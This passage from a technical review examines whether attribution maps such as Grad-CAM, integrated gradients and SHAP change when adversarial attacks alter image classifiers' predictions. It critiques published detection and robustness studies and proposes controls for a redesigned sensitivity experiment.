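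A map can satisfy the bound without being informative. A method that divided each class score equally among all the pixels would satisfy completeness, but its maps would be uniformly grey. In the example, the old class's map would go from 1.5 at every pixel to 0.75, the new class's map would go from 0.75 to 1.5, and D would again be 3. The bound depends only on the class scores, so a discrepancy above it does not show that a map identified the pixels responsible for the changed decision.

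The guaranteed change can also be small. In the earlier example of a husky that becomes a malamute, the margin is 1.0, so the bound is only 0.5. D is 0.9, about 11% of the attribution in a typical map in that example, and harmless noise might produce a change that large. Images with small margins are usually the easiest to attack, and for them the bound is close to zero.

Completeness is essential to the guarantee that a changed prediction changes the attributions. The plain gradient lacks it, and on a linear classifier FGSM can flip the prediction without changing either class's gradient map.

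Integrated gradients has the property, apart from errors in the numerical sum. If both images have the same baseline, the baseline score cancels in the first line of the proof. Class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM, also has the property. CAM works on networks that average each of their last feature maps over the image and compute every class score as a weighted sum of these averages. It adds the feature maps with the same weights, so the cells of its map sum to the class score, apart from a constant that also cancels.

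On such a network, Grad-CAM computes the same map as CAM up to a scale factor, then sets negative totals to zero, which breaks completeness. If an attack changes the map from (4, 2, 0, −1) to (4, 2, 0, −4), the class score falls from 5 to 2, but the displayed map is (4, 2, 0, 0) in both cases.

Other ways of measuring the change weaken the bound. If the same total change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 map, its Euclidean norm is 224 times smaller than its ℓ1 norm. Averaging over all the classes instead of two lowers the guaranteed change, because the other classes' maps need not change. With 1,000 classes, the guaranteed average is a thousandth of the margin. The bound still holds for maps that attribute probabilities if they satisfy completeness, but the margin is then a difference between two probabilities, so the bound cannot exceed 0.5.

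### How much the maps changed in practice

Boopathy and colleagues compared the discrepancy with the bound for small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the median discrepancy was 9.82 and the median bound was 8.11. On CIFAR-10, the medians were 4.36 and 3.54. The researchers conclude that the bound is quite tight, but the two medians may come from different images, so comparing them does not show how tight the bound is for any single image. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 discrepancies were 0.86 or lower, about a fifth of the median discrepancy.

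No such bound exists for a single class, because all the change may occur in the other class. An attacker can optimise to change the prediction while keeping the map for one class similar. Boopathy and colleagues measured the smallest discrepancy that such attacks left, using 1, 2 or all classes, and divided each difference by the range of the clean map.

With CAM, the remaining two-class discrepancy was larger than the one-class discrepancy by 6% on MNIST, 28% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. A larger budget also helped the attacker less with the two-class discrepancy. On CIFAR-10, raising the budget by 60% changed the two-class discrepancy by about 3% and the one-class discrepancy by about 9%.

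These differences support the two-class measure, but they are smaller than one might expect from the theory. With integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the two figures were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 4.95. One likely reason is that the budgets ranged only from the smallest that could fool the network to 1.6 times that amount, which left little freedom to control the maps as well.

### Training against the discrepancy

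If no perturbation within the budget can raise the discrepancy D to half the margin, none can change the prediction. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a penalty on D to the ordinary training loss. The wrong class an attack will produce isn't known during training, so they replaced the new class with an average over all wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities on the perturbed image.

One version of the training looks for the perturbation that changes the maps most, and the other for the one that raises the classification loss most. Neither trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly, as adversarial training does. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on clean images and after 200 steps of PGD:

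| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.5 | 6.0 | 77.0 | 4.0 |
| Adversarial | 98.0 | 89.0 | 72.0 | 17.0 | 79.0 | 7.0 |
| One-class penalty | 97.5 | 12.5 | 68.5 | 6.5 | not reported | not reported |
| Two-class penalty, perturbation aimed at maps | 95.0 | 79.0 | 73.5 | 27.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 |
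| Two-class penalty, perturbation aimed at label | 95.0 | 84.5 | 69.0 | 29.0 | 65.5 | 26.5 |

The two-class penalty made all three networks far more robust than ordinary training did, without any training on the labels of attacked images. This is good evidence that the discrepancy is connected to the decision. The one-class penalty improved robustness much less on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The comparison with adversarial training is less clear. The Restricted ImageNet networks were trained with a budget of 0.003, about a tenth of the 8/255 in the table, so the adversarially trained network faced a much stronger attack than it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, the result depends on the network. The table shows a residual network, but with a small convolutional network at the same budget, adversarial training kept 28.5% accuracy, the one-class penalty 26.5% and the map-aimed two-class penalty 21.5%.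 The last two results do not support the claim that the second class is essential, though they differ by only ten images if the tests used 200, as the paper says of its main MNIST test.

A small discrepancy does not by itself prove robustness either. Dividing all of a network's class scores by ten would divide both D and the margin by ten, and the same attacks would still succeed. The ordinary training loss discourages such scaling because it rewards confident correct predictions, but experiments are needed to show how well this works. Boopathy and colleagues checked that accuracy kept falling as the attack got a larger budget or more steps, which rules out some common faults in such tests. But they did not use AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year.

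They also attacked the maps directly while keeping the prediction the same. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Kendall's rank correlation between the clean and attacked CAM maps was −0.09 for the ordinary network, 0.86 after adversarial training and 0.91 after training with the penalty aimed at the maps. On Restricted ImageNet at ε = 8/255, the corresponding values were 0.67, 0.88 and 0.95. Both kinds of training made CAM maps harder to manipulate, but at ε = 0.4 on MNIST the correlation fell to 0.14 after adversarial training and 0.32 with the penalty.

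### Changed predictions in intrusion detection

If changed predictions also change the attributions, those attributions might reveal an attack. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) tested this idea on an LSTM and a GRU, two recurrent networks that processed sequences of network traffic. FGSM cut the share of records classified correctly from about 96% for both networks to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU.

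The detector compared each record's SHAP values before and after the attack. It raised an alarm when the average change was large or when few of the most important features stayed the same. On 2,000 records, it caught 72% of the positive cases for the LSTM and 71% for the GRU, with false-alarm rates of 15.5% and 13.9%. The AUCs were 0.70 and 0.73, down from 0.82 and 0.75 in a first test that used 100 records and estimated SHAP values differently.

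In the 100-record test, every record had been attacked, and a record counted as positive if its prediction had changed and negative if it had not. A false alarm was therefore an attacked record whose prediction had not changed, rather than a clean record, as the term usually means. The larger test seems to have used the same labels. Its published figures imply that about 37% of the LSTM cases and 47% of the GRU cases were positive, and FGSM changed the same shares of predictions.

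The detector needs the clean version of each record, and anyone who has it can find changed predictions by running the network on both versions. The result still shows that the size of the change in these attributions is a rather weak guide to whether the prediction changed, because the detector ranked a record with a changed prediction above one with an unchanged prediction only 70–73% of the time.

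### Detection from a single image

A deployed detector has only the image it receives, so it cannot compute D and the bound does not apply to it. It has to rely on a statistic that differs between the attribution maps of typical clean and attacked images.

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, blanked out the pixels with the highest integrated-gradients values and checked whether the label changed. They reasoned that a wrong decision depends on a few pixels, while a correct one has wider support. On ImageNet, blanking 0.4% of the pixels changed the label of 71–76% of FGSM images (depending on the budget), 71% of PGD images and 33% of clean images. On MNIST, blanking the top 20% changed the label of 72% of FGSM images, 68% of PGD images and 19% of clean images.

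A false-alarm rate of 33% is too high for most uses. If 100 of 10,000 incoming images were attacked and the detector caught 75 of them, it would also raise about 3,270 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 45 would be real. The method did much better on visible stickers that make the network classify an image as a banana, a toaster or a baseball, with detection rates between 98% and 99.7%. These stickers concentrate the evidence in one place, whereas FGSM changes every pixel. An image attacked with FGSM may lose its new label simply because it lies near a decision boundary. Blanking the same number of random pixels would help to show whether that is the reason.

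*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the spread of the attributions instead. It sets one input value at a time to zero and records how much the predicted class's probability falls. After an attack, these falls typically varied more from pixel to pixel. The full method also measures the spread for neurons in the middle layers and combines the results using a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked images. It is slow because each input value requires a separate run of the network.

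The next table gives detection rates for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at three false-alarm rates. (The attack they call PGD follows the BIM formula.)

| Attack used to train the detector | Attack used to test it | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| PGD | PGD | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| PGD, mixed budgets | PGD, ε = 0.03 | 89% | 98% | 99% |
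| PGD, mixed budgets | PGD, ε = 0.005 | 9% | 23% | 33% |
| Carlini–Wagner | PGD | 21% | 48% | 65% |
| Carlini–Wagner | FGSM | 4% | 14% | 37% |

The results in the first two rows are impressive, but they require the right training examples. A detector trained on Carlini–Wagner images caught only 4% of FGSM images at a 1% false-alarm rate, hardly better than guessing. Yang and colleagues say that their method transfers to unknown attacks and has a clear advantage at low false-alarm rates. Their results support this for some attacks but not for FGSM, where two of the three rival detectors did slightly better at a 1% false-alarm rate. The task also mattered: on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and was tested with a different network, the detector caught only 31% of FGSM images at the same false-alarm rate, even with FGSM images in the training data.

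Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, computed SHAP values for the neurons in the second-to-last layer, one set per class, and trained a second network to detect attacks from the resulting table. In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. Two of the five distinctive rows normally found in the car's table remained, and part of the pattern typical of cats appeared. Like the two-class discrepancy, the table retains information about both the old and the new class.

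On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fidel and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.97, including for kinds of attack the detector was not trained on. However, AUC is not measured at a fixed false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.974 alongside the 31% detection rate on CIFAR-100.

These detection rates all come from attacks that targeted the classifier without also trying to evade the detector. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier and the attributions can each be attacked separately, but argue that a successful attacker would have to defeat both at once. Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier detector because an attacker could defeat both at once. Maseno and colleagues say they did not test attackers who take the explanations into account. Direct attacks on maps often succeed, so an attacker who knew about the detector would probably lower these detection rates, perhaps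 by a great deal.

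## What a better sensitivity test has to show

An experimenter, unlike a deployed detector, has the clean version of every attacked image, access to the network, and as many control images as computing time allows. With these resources, an experiment on Nur and Sadat's 189 photographs could show whether the maps stayed stable, whether they failed to reflect a changed decision, or whether the scores missed a change in the maps. The experiment would need several additions, each to guard against a particular wrong conclusion.

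### Paired differences and statistical power

The analysis should use the difference between each photograph's clean and attacked scores instead of comparing the mean clean score with the mean attacked score. This reveals changes that cancel out in the means. It also removes variation between photographs, such as the higher IoU that large objects tend to get, which could otherwise hide a small but consistent fall.

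How much 189 photographs can show depends on the spread of these differences, which Nur and Sadat did not report. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points (an assumption), the standard error of the mean difference would be 10/√189, or 0.73 points. The next table shows how many standard errors Grad-CAM's falls in IoU would amount to under three assumptions:

| Assumed standard deviation | Standard error | Fall of 1.91 under BIM | Fall of 0.99 under FGSM |
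|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.36 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 points | 0.73 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 points | 1.45 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The usual threshold is about two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 10, the BIM result exceeds it and the FGSM result does not. But Nur and Sadat made six IoU comparisons (three methods under two attacks), and the simplest correction for multiple comparisons raises the threshold to 2.64 standard errors, which the BIM result just misses. Choosing one main comparison in advance would make this correction unnecessary.

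The FGSM result would not show that the maps stayed stable, either. Its 95% interval would run from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.4. Showing that IoU stayed the same requires deciding beforehand how large a change is negligible, say 2 points, and then finding that the whole interval lies within that limit. Under the same assumption, 189 photographs give an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of about 2 points. Detecting a fall of 0.99 points with the same probability would take about 800 photographs.

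### Old and new class, kept and changed predictions

For each photograph, the experiment should compute four maps, M(x, a), M(x′, a), M(x, b) and M(x′, b), where a is the originally predicted class and b is the new one. If the prediction doesn't change, b can be the runner-up class. Comparing M(x, a) with M(x′, a), and M(x, b) with M(x′, b), helps avoid mistaking a swap of maps between the classes, as in the four-pixel example, for stability.

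The results also need splitting by whether the predicted class changed. Otherwise, photographs where the attack failed count as evidence that an explanation method is stable. Under BIM, roughly 84 predictions would change and 105 would not. If the standard deviation were 10 points in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 1.5 points. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.1 points. That is barely enough, because the groups would differ by only 4.3 points even if the whole fall under BIM came from the changed predictions.

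The two groups also differ in that photographs whose predictions change easily tend to have small classification margins, and their maps may be less stable to begin with. One remedy is to raise the budget in small steps and compare maps of the same photograph just below and just above the point where its label changes. The image hardly differs between those two steps, so a large difference between the maps for the predicted class would come mainly from the change in which class is being explained.

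### A noise floor

Some change in a map is unavoidable, and a test that doesn't estimate it may attribute to the attack a change that any disturbance would have caused. SmoothGrad and LIME need repeated runs on the same unaltered photograph with new random seeds. All methods need a control that adds or subtracts ε at each pixel value with equal probability. FGSM changes the values by the same amount as this control, so any further change in the map must come from the signs that FGSM takes from the gradient. BIM often changes a pixel by less than ε, so its control should keep the size of each change and randomise only the sign.

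Repetto and colleagues' medical-imaging protocol combines natural noise with adversarial changes. They tested ten explanation methods on eight networks, using retinal scans, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. The natural changes were reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. The attack was similar to Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack, with a budget of 2 grey levels and 100 steps.

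They compared maps using SSIM, Euclidean distance and a new score, *convolution density agreement*. This score blurs each map over 3 × 3 pixels, divides it by its total and measures how similarly the two maps distribute their importance, with 1 for identical maps. They rated SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks under attack. These are its scores on skin lesions with ResNet50:

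| Change to the image | Agreement | SSIM | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the map | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.49 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.77 | 0.62 | 9.54 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.61 | 9.59 |
| Speckle noise | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.60 |

The four rows are almost the same, although the changes to the images had little in common. SmoothGrad adds new random noise on every run, so two runs on an untouched image might also differ by about this much. In that case, the scores would mostly measure SmoothGrad's randomness rather than the attack's effect. Comparing two runs on the same clean image would show whether this is so.

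A separate floor for each method would also help when scores conflict. Under JPEG compression, Grad-CAM++ did better than SmoothGrad on agreement (0.83 against 0.77) and SSIM (0.78 against 0.61), but its Euclidean distance was much larger (25.88 against 9.59). Grad-CAM++ maps are broad and smooth, while SmoothGrad maps tend to be sparse, so a given distance does not represent the same amount of change in both. Dividing each method's distance by its own floor would make the comparison fairer.

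Repetto and colleagues did not split the natural-noise results by whether the predicted class changed. JPEG compression lowered ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions from 0.91 to 0.77, so their averages include many pictures whose predicted class changed, and we cannot tell how much those pictures affected the averages.

### Positive controls for the score

A *positive control* is a case in which the explanation is known to have changed. If a score stays constant in that case too, a constant score under FGSM can't show whether the maps changed. Nur and Sadat's experiment had no such control.

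The simplest control, which needs no network, is to move the highlighted region of a clean map to another part of the animal and recompute the score. IoU with the object mask would fail this control, as the dog example showed. Another control is to attack the map itself, as Ghorbani and colleagues did. This checks the whole procedure, but a measure other than the score being tested, such as the displacement of the map's centre, has to confirm that the map moved.

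Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built similar controls into MetaQuantus, a framework for testing scores. They reason that nobody can check directly whether a score measures what it should, because the correct explanation of a neural network's decision is unknown. But one can check whether the score responds sensibly to disturbances. It should hardly change after a minor disturbance that preserves the prediction, and it should worsen after a disruptive one that changes the prediction.

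They disturbed either the image or the network. For images, they added random values of up to 0.001 in the minor case and up to 1 in the disruptive case. For networks, they multiplied every weight by a random number, which was close to 1 in the minor case and varied widely in the disruptive case. They kept the explained class the same throughout. They tested ten scores, two for each of five properties, and none behaved ideally.

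On ImageNet, the pointing game, which records whether a map's highest value lies on the object, worsened in only 20% of cases after one kind of disruptive change and in 3% after the other. This is partly because it records only hits and misses, so a miss cannot get worse. But the other localisation score, the share of a map's importance that lies on the object, also worsened in only 57% and 36% of cases, which is about chance level. A faithfulness score that removes pixels in order of importance did better, at 57% and 86%.

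The ten scores did not include IoU, so these findings are only indirect evidence about Nur and Sadat's results. However, the findings do show that localisation scores can respond weakly to changes far more drastic than FGSM.

One of the four parts of MetaQuantus's overall score is the average p-value from a test of whether minor noise shifted the evaluated metric's scores. If the noise moves those scores up and down at random, the p-values average about 0.5, and most of the values Hedström and colleagues report are close to that. A perfectly sensible metric would therefore reach only about 0.875 overall, and a metric whose scores never change has an advantage on this part.

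### Changes confined to known regions

An attack confined to one region is a stronger positive control, because the experimenter knows which pixels changed the label. *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed such attacks as a source of correct explanations. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues extended the idea to 13 explanation methods and five ImageNet networks in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (*Neural Computing and Applications*, 2022).

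They attacked each picture with PGD and divided the perturbation into segments, either 16 rectangles or about 11 superpixels. In one experiment, they added to the clean picture only the three segments that an explanation ranked highest. They reasoned that if the explanation had found the cause of the new prediction, these segments should be enough to change the label.

The three top segments usually did not change the label. On ResNet-50, the three top superpixels changed it for 44.7% of pictures with LIME, 36.2% with guided backpropagation and about 27% with integrated gradients or plain gradients. With rectangles, all four rates were between 15% and 18%. Part of the gap comes from area, since three of 11 superpixels cover more of a picture than three of 16 rectangles. When Hoedt and colleagues added equal percentages of the segments instead, LIME still did better with superpixels, but the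 gradient methods did better with rectangles.

In the other experiment, they added only the one, three or five segments with the strongest perturbation, kept the pictures whose labels still changed, and checked whether the explanations found those segments. With a single perturbed segment on Inception v3, every method missed it in most cases. But choosing a segment at random would find it only 6% of the time, so a method can miss in most cases and still do much better than chance.

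Hoedt and colleagues treat the perturbed segments as the ground truth and conclude that the methods often fail to find what is relevant to a prediction. When only one segment differs from the clean picture, the change there certainly caused the change of label. But a map for the new class answers another question, namely what supports that class in the attacked picture. An invented example shows the difference:

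| Class and image | Head | Coat | Background | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old class, clean and attacked | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| New class, clean | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| New class, attacked | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 8.8 |

The attack changed the decision by altering only the background. A correct map for the new class still ranks the background last, because the head and coat contribute much more to the score. Hoedt and colleagues would count this map as a failure. Subtracting the new class's clean map from its attacked map gives (0, 0, 0.8), which identifies the background.

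Confined attacks therefore provide a ground truth for the *change* between two maps, but only a rough one for a single map. The single-map ground truth is even rougher when three or five segments are perturbed, because some of them may not have been necessary. The method suits the redesigned experiment well, since it already compares clean and attacked maps.

### Randomised networks

A method also needs a check on whether its maps depend on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. They randomized all the weights at once, layer by layer, and in single layers. If a map stays the same when the weights are randomized, its stability under attack doesn't count in the method's favor. A second test compares the trained network's maps with those of a network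 trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these verdicts depend on the test images. Its pictures contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both passed the test. In an ordinary photograph with one prominent object, a trained and a random network may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight.

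The result also depends on how one randomises the weights and compares the maps. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the rank correlation fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was random and stayed there, so it could not distinguish a slightly randomised network from a fully randomised one. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new network design and found the maps more similar by Pearson correlation, which compares their values, than by rank correlation.

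For Nur and Sadat's experiment, randomising the network's weights would also give a scale for judging changes in IoU. Grad-CAM's IoU was 34.66% on clean images and fell by 1.91 points under BIM. If random weights lowered it to 15%, the fall under BIM would be about a tenth of the fall caused by erasing everything the network had learned. If they lowered it only to 33%, BIM would have reduced IoU more than randomisation did, and IoU would be nearly useless for judging the attack's effect on explanations.

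### Average, worst-case and probabilistic claims

"The explanation is stable" can mean that the map changes little under typical noise, that no perturbation within the budget changes it much, or that only a very small share of perturbations do so. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues) estimated both the worst case and the share. It considered two kinds of failure: the map changes but the prediction doesn't, or the prediction changes but the map doesn't. It counted maps as different if their correlation was below 0.4 and as similar if above 0.6.

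For the worst case, they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with many perturbed versions of an image, keeps mainly those that come closest to the goal, exchanges parts between them, makes random alterations and repeats. It needs only the maps and predictions, so it also works for LIME. With 500,000 samples each, it found much larger values of max-sensitivity (the largest change in the map) than random sampling did:

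| Images | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 15.2 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 |
| CelebA (faces) | 11.3 | 192.2 |

On CelebA, half a million random samples underestimated the maximum change by at least a factor of 17. The true factor may be larger, because a genetic algorithm is not guaranteed to find the maximum.

Huang and colleagues used *subset simulation* to estimate the share of perturbations that cause a failure. This method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the 10% of samples closest to failure, generates new samples from that region and repeats. Five rounds reach events with a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In one MNIST test, about one in 200,000 perturbations changed the map but not the prediction. The estimate took 15,000 samples, while ordinary sampling would have needed about 11 million for the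 same precision.

Their results for unchanged maps are especially relevant to Nur and Sadat. When the algorithm searched for images with a wrong prediction and a preserved map, the map's correlation with the original averaged 0.93 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 on CelebA. An attacker can therefore change the label and keep the map. But preserved maps were rare among random perturbations. On MNIST, typically about one in 1,300 of the perturbations that changed the label also preserved the map. Neither result measures how often FGSM and BIM preserve the map.

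### Failed attacks and certified bounds

One successful attack proves that a map is unstable near an image, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the map is stable. The attack may have taken too few steps or optimised the wrong objective, or the map may have had a gradient of zero, as plain gradient maps do in a network with ReLU. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows two altered maps of the same image. The one closer to the original by distance shared only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the other shared 92%. An attack that maximises distance can therefore leave the top pixels in place, even if another attack could have moved them.

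Raising ε is a useful check. When Repetto and colleagues raised it from 1 to 16 grey levels, the maps moved further from the originals on all three of their scores. If a score stays flat even when ε is large enough to ruin the picture, the likely cause is a faulty attack, an insensitive score or a change too small to distinguish from noise. More steps, new starting points and a search without gradients help to distinguish these causes.

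Only a *certificate*, a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation within the budget, can rule out a successful attack. For the top k pixels, one can derive a simple condition. Let h be the gap between the attribution of pixel i, which is in the top k, and that of pixel j, which is not. Let L_i and L_j be the fastest rates at which these attributions can change anywhere within a distance ε of the image. If

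h > ε(L_i + L_j)

for every such pair, no perturbation of length ε or less can change the top k. The difficulty lies in finding L_i and L_j. In a network with ReLU, the plain gradient jumps wherever two linear pieces meet, so these rates have no finite value if such a boundary lies within reach.

Chen and colleagues prove something weaker than their title suggests. Their limits apply to the *average* gap over a set of perturbed images and over the straight lines leading to them. This average can be positive even if one perturbation reverses the order, and an attacker needs only one. For example, if the gap is 1 for 99 perturbations and −5 for the hundredth, the average is still 0.94. Their lower limit also uses only the curvature at the original image, so it is reliable only if the curvature changes little within the budget. They train networks to have larger gaps and less curvature, which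 should make attacks harder but does not rule them out.

### Faithfulness on the attacked image

An explanation map may pass every stability check and still fail to show a change in what the network relies on. Detecting this failure requires altering the attacked image and running the network again.

A suitable test restores the clean values of the pixels ranked highest in the new class's map and records how far the new class's lead over the old one falls. Restoring random regions of the same size provides a baseline. The test reverses Hoedt and colleagues' first experiment and avoids grey patches or random colours, which can alter a network's predictions for reasons unrelated to the explanation. However, it measures where the attack had its effect, so a map that correctly shows other evidence for the new class could score badly. The experiment should therefore also apply the test to the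 change between the clean and attacked maps, and include the usual test of removing the highlighted pixels.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, show how much the results of such removal tests depend on how the tests are run. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which does not use the network. They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each of 10,000 pictures, starting with either the most or the least important, and recorded how much the network's confidence fell.

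When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input ranked best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP ranked best with a random colour. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. Edge detectors give low values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas removes little information.

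Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether different pictures ranked the methods in the same order. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance, was at most 0.48, and only 0.37 without the edge detector. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. They used one small network and present their results as a warning rather than a general law. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) has since adapted two of their checks. The redesigned experiment should therefore use more than one kind of replacement and base its conclusions on many photographs.

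### The 189 photographs again

The redesigned experiment would keep Nur and Sadat's photographs, masks, network and three explanation methods. The researchers would report BIM's step size and the scale of the network's input, and confirm that BIM at 6.4 grey levels changes nearly all the predictions. They would also test smaller budgets, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 grey levels, so that enough predictions stay the same to compare with those that change.

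Each photograph would have one clean version and, at each of the five budgets, four versions altered by FGSM, BIM, random signs and an attack on the map. Explaining two classes for each version would produce about 8,000 Grad-CAM maps, which take little computation. LIME might need 1,000 runs of the network per map and several seeds, so it would be run on only a random subset of the photographs.

The main score would be the overlap between the top 15% of pixels in the clean and attacked maps for the same class. The test would also report IoU against the object mask. The next table gives four invented sets of results for Grad-CAM overlap. The positive control is a clean map whose highlighted region has been moved to another part of the animal.

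| Positive control | Random signs | BIM, prediction kept | BIM, prediction changed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 97% | 96% | 96% | The score is insensitive, so nothing follows about the maps |
| 30% | 92% | 91% | 91% | The maps were stable under this attack |
| 30% | 92% | 60% | 60% | The maps respond to the attack but not specifically to the changed decision |
| 30% | 92% | 85% | 55% | The maps change more when the decision changes |

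IoU against the mask could easily produce the first row, but a correctly computed overlap could not. If the overlap produced the third or fourth row while IoU fell by only a point or two, Nur and Sadat's suspicion about their scores would be right.

The second row needs the faithfulness test. Suppose restoring the highlighted pixels brings back the old label for 70% of the changed predictions, while restoring random regions of the same size does so for 20%. The maps would then be stable and still mark pixels that matter to the decision. If both figures were 20% and removing the highlighted pixels also had no more effect than removing random ones, the maps would be stable but would not show what the new decision depended on.
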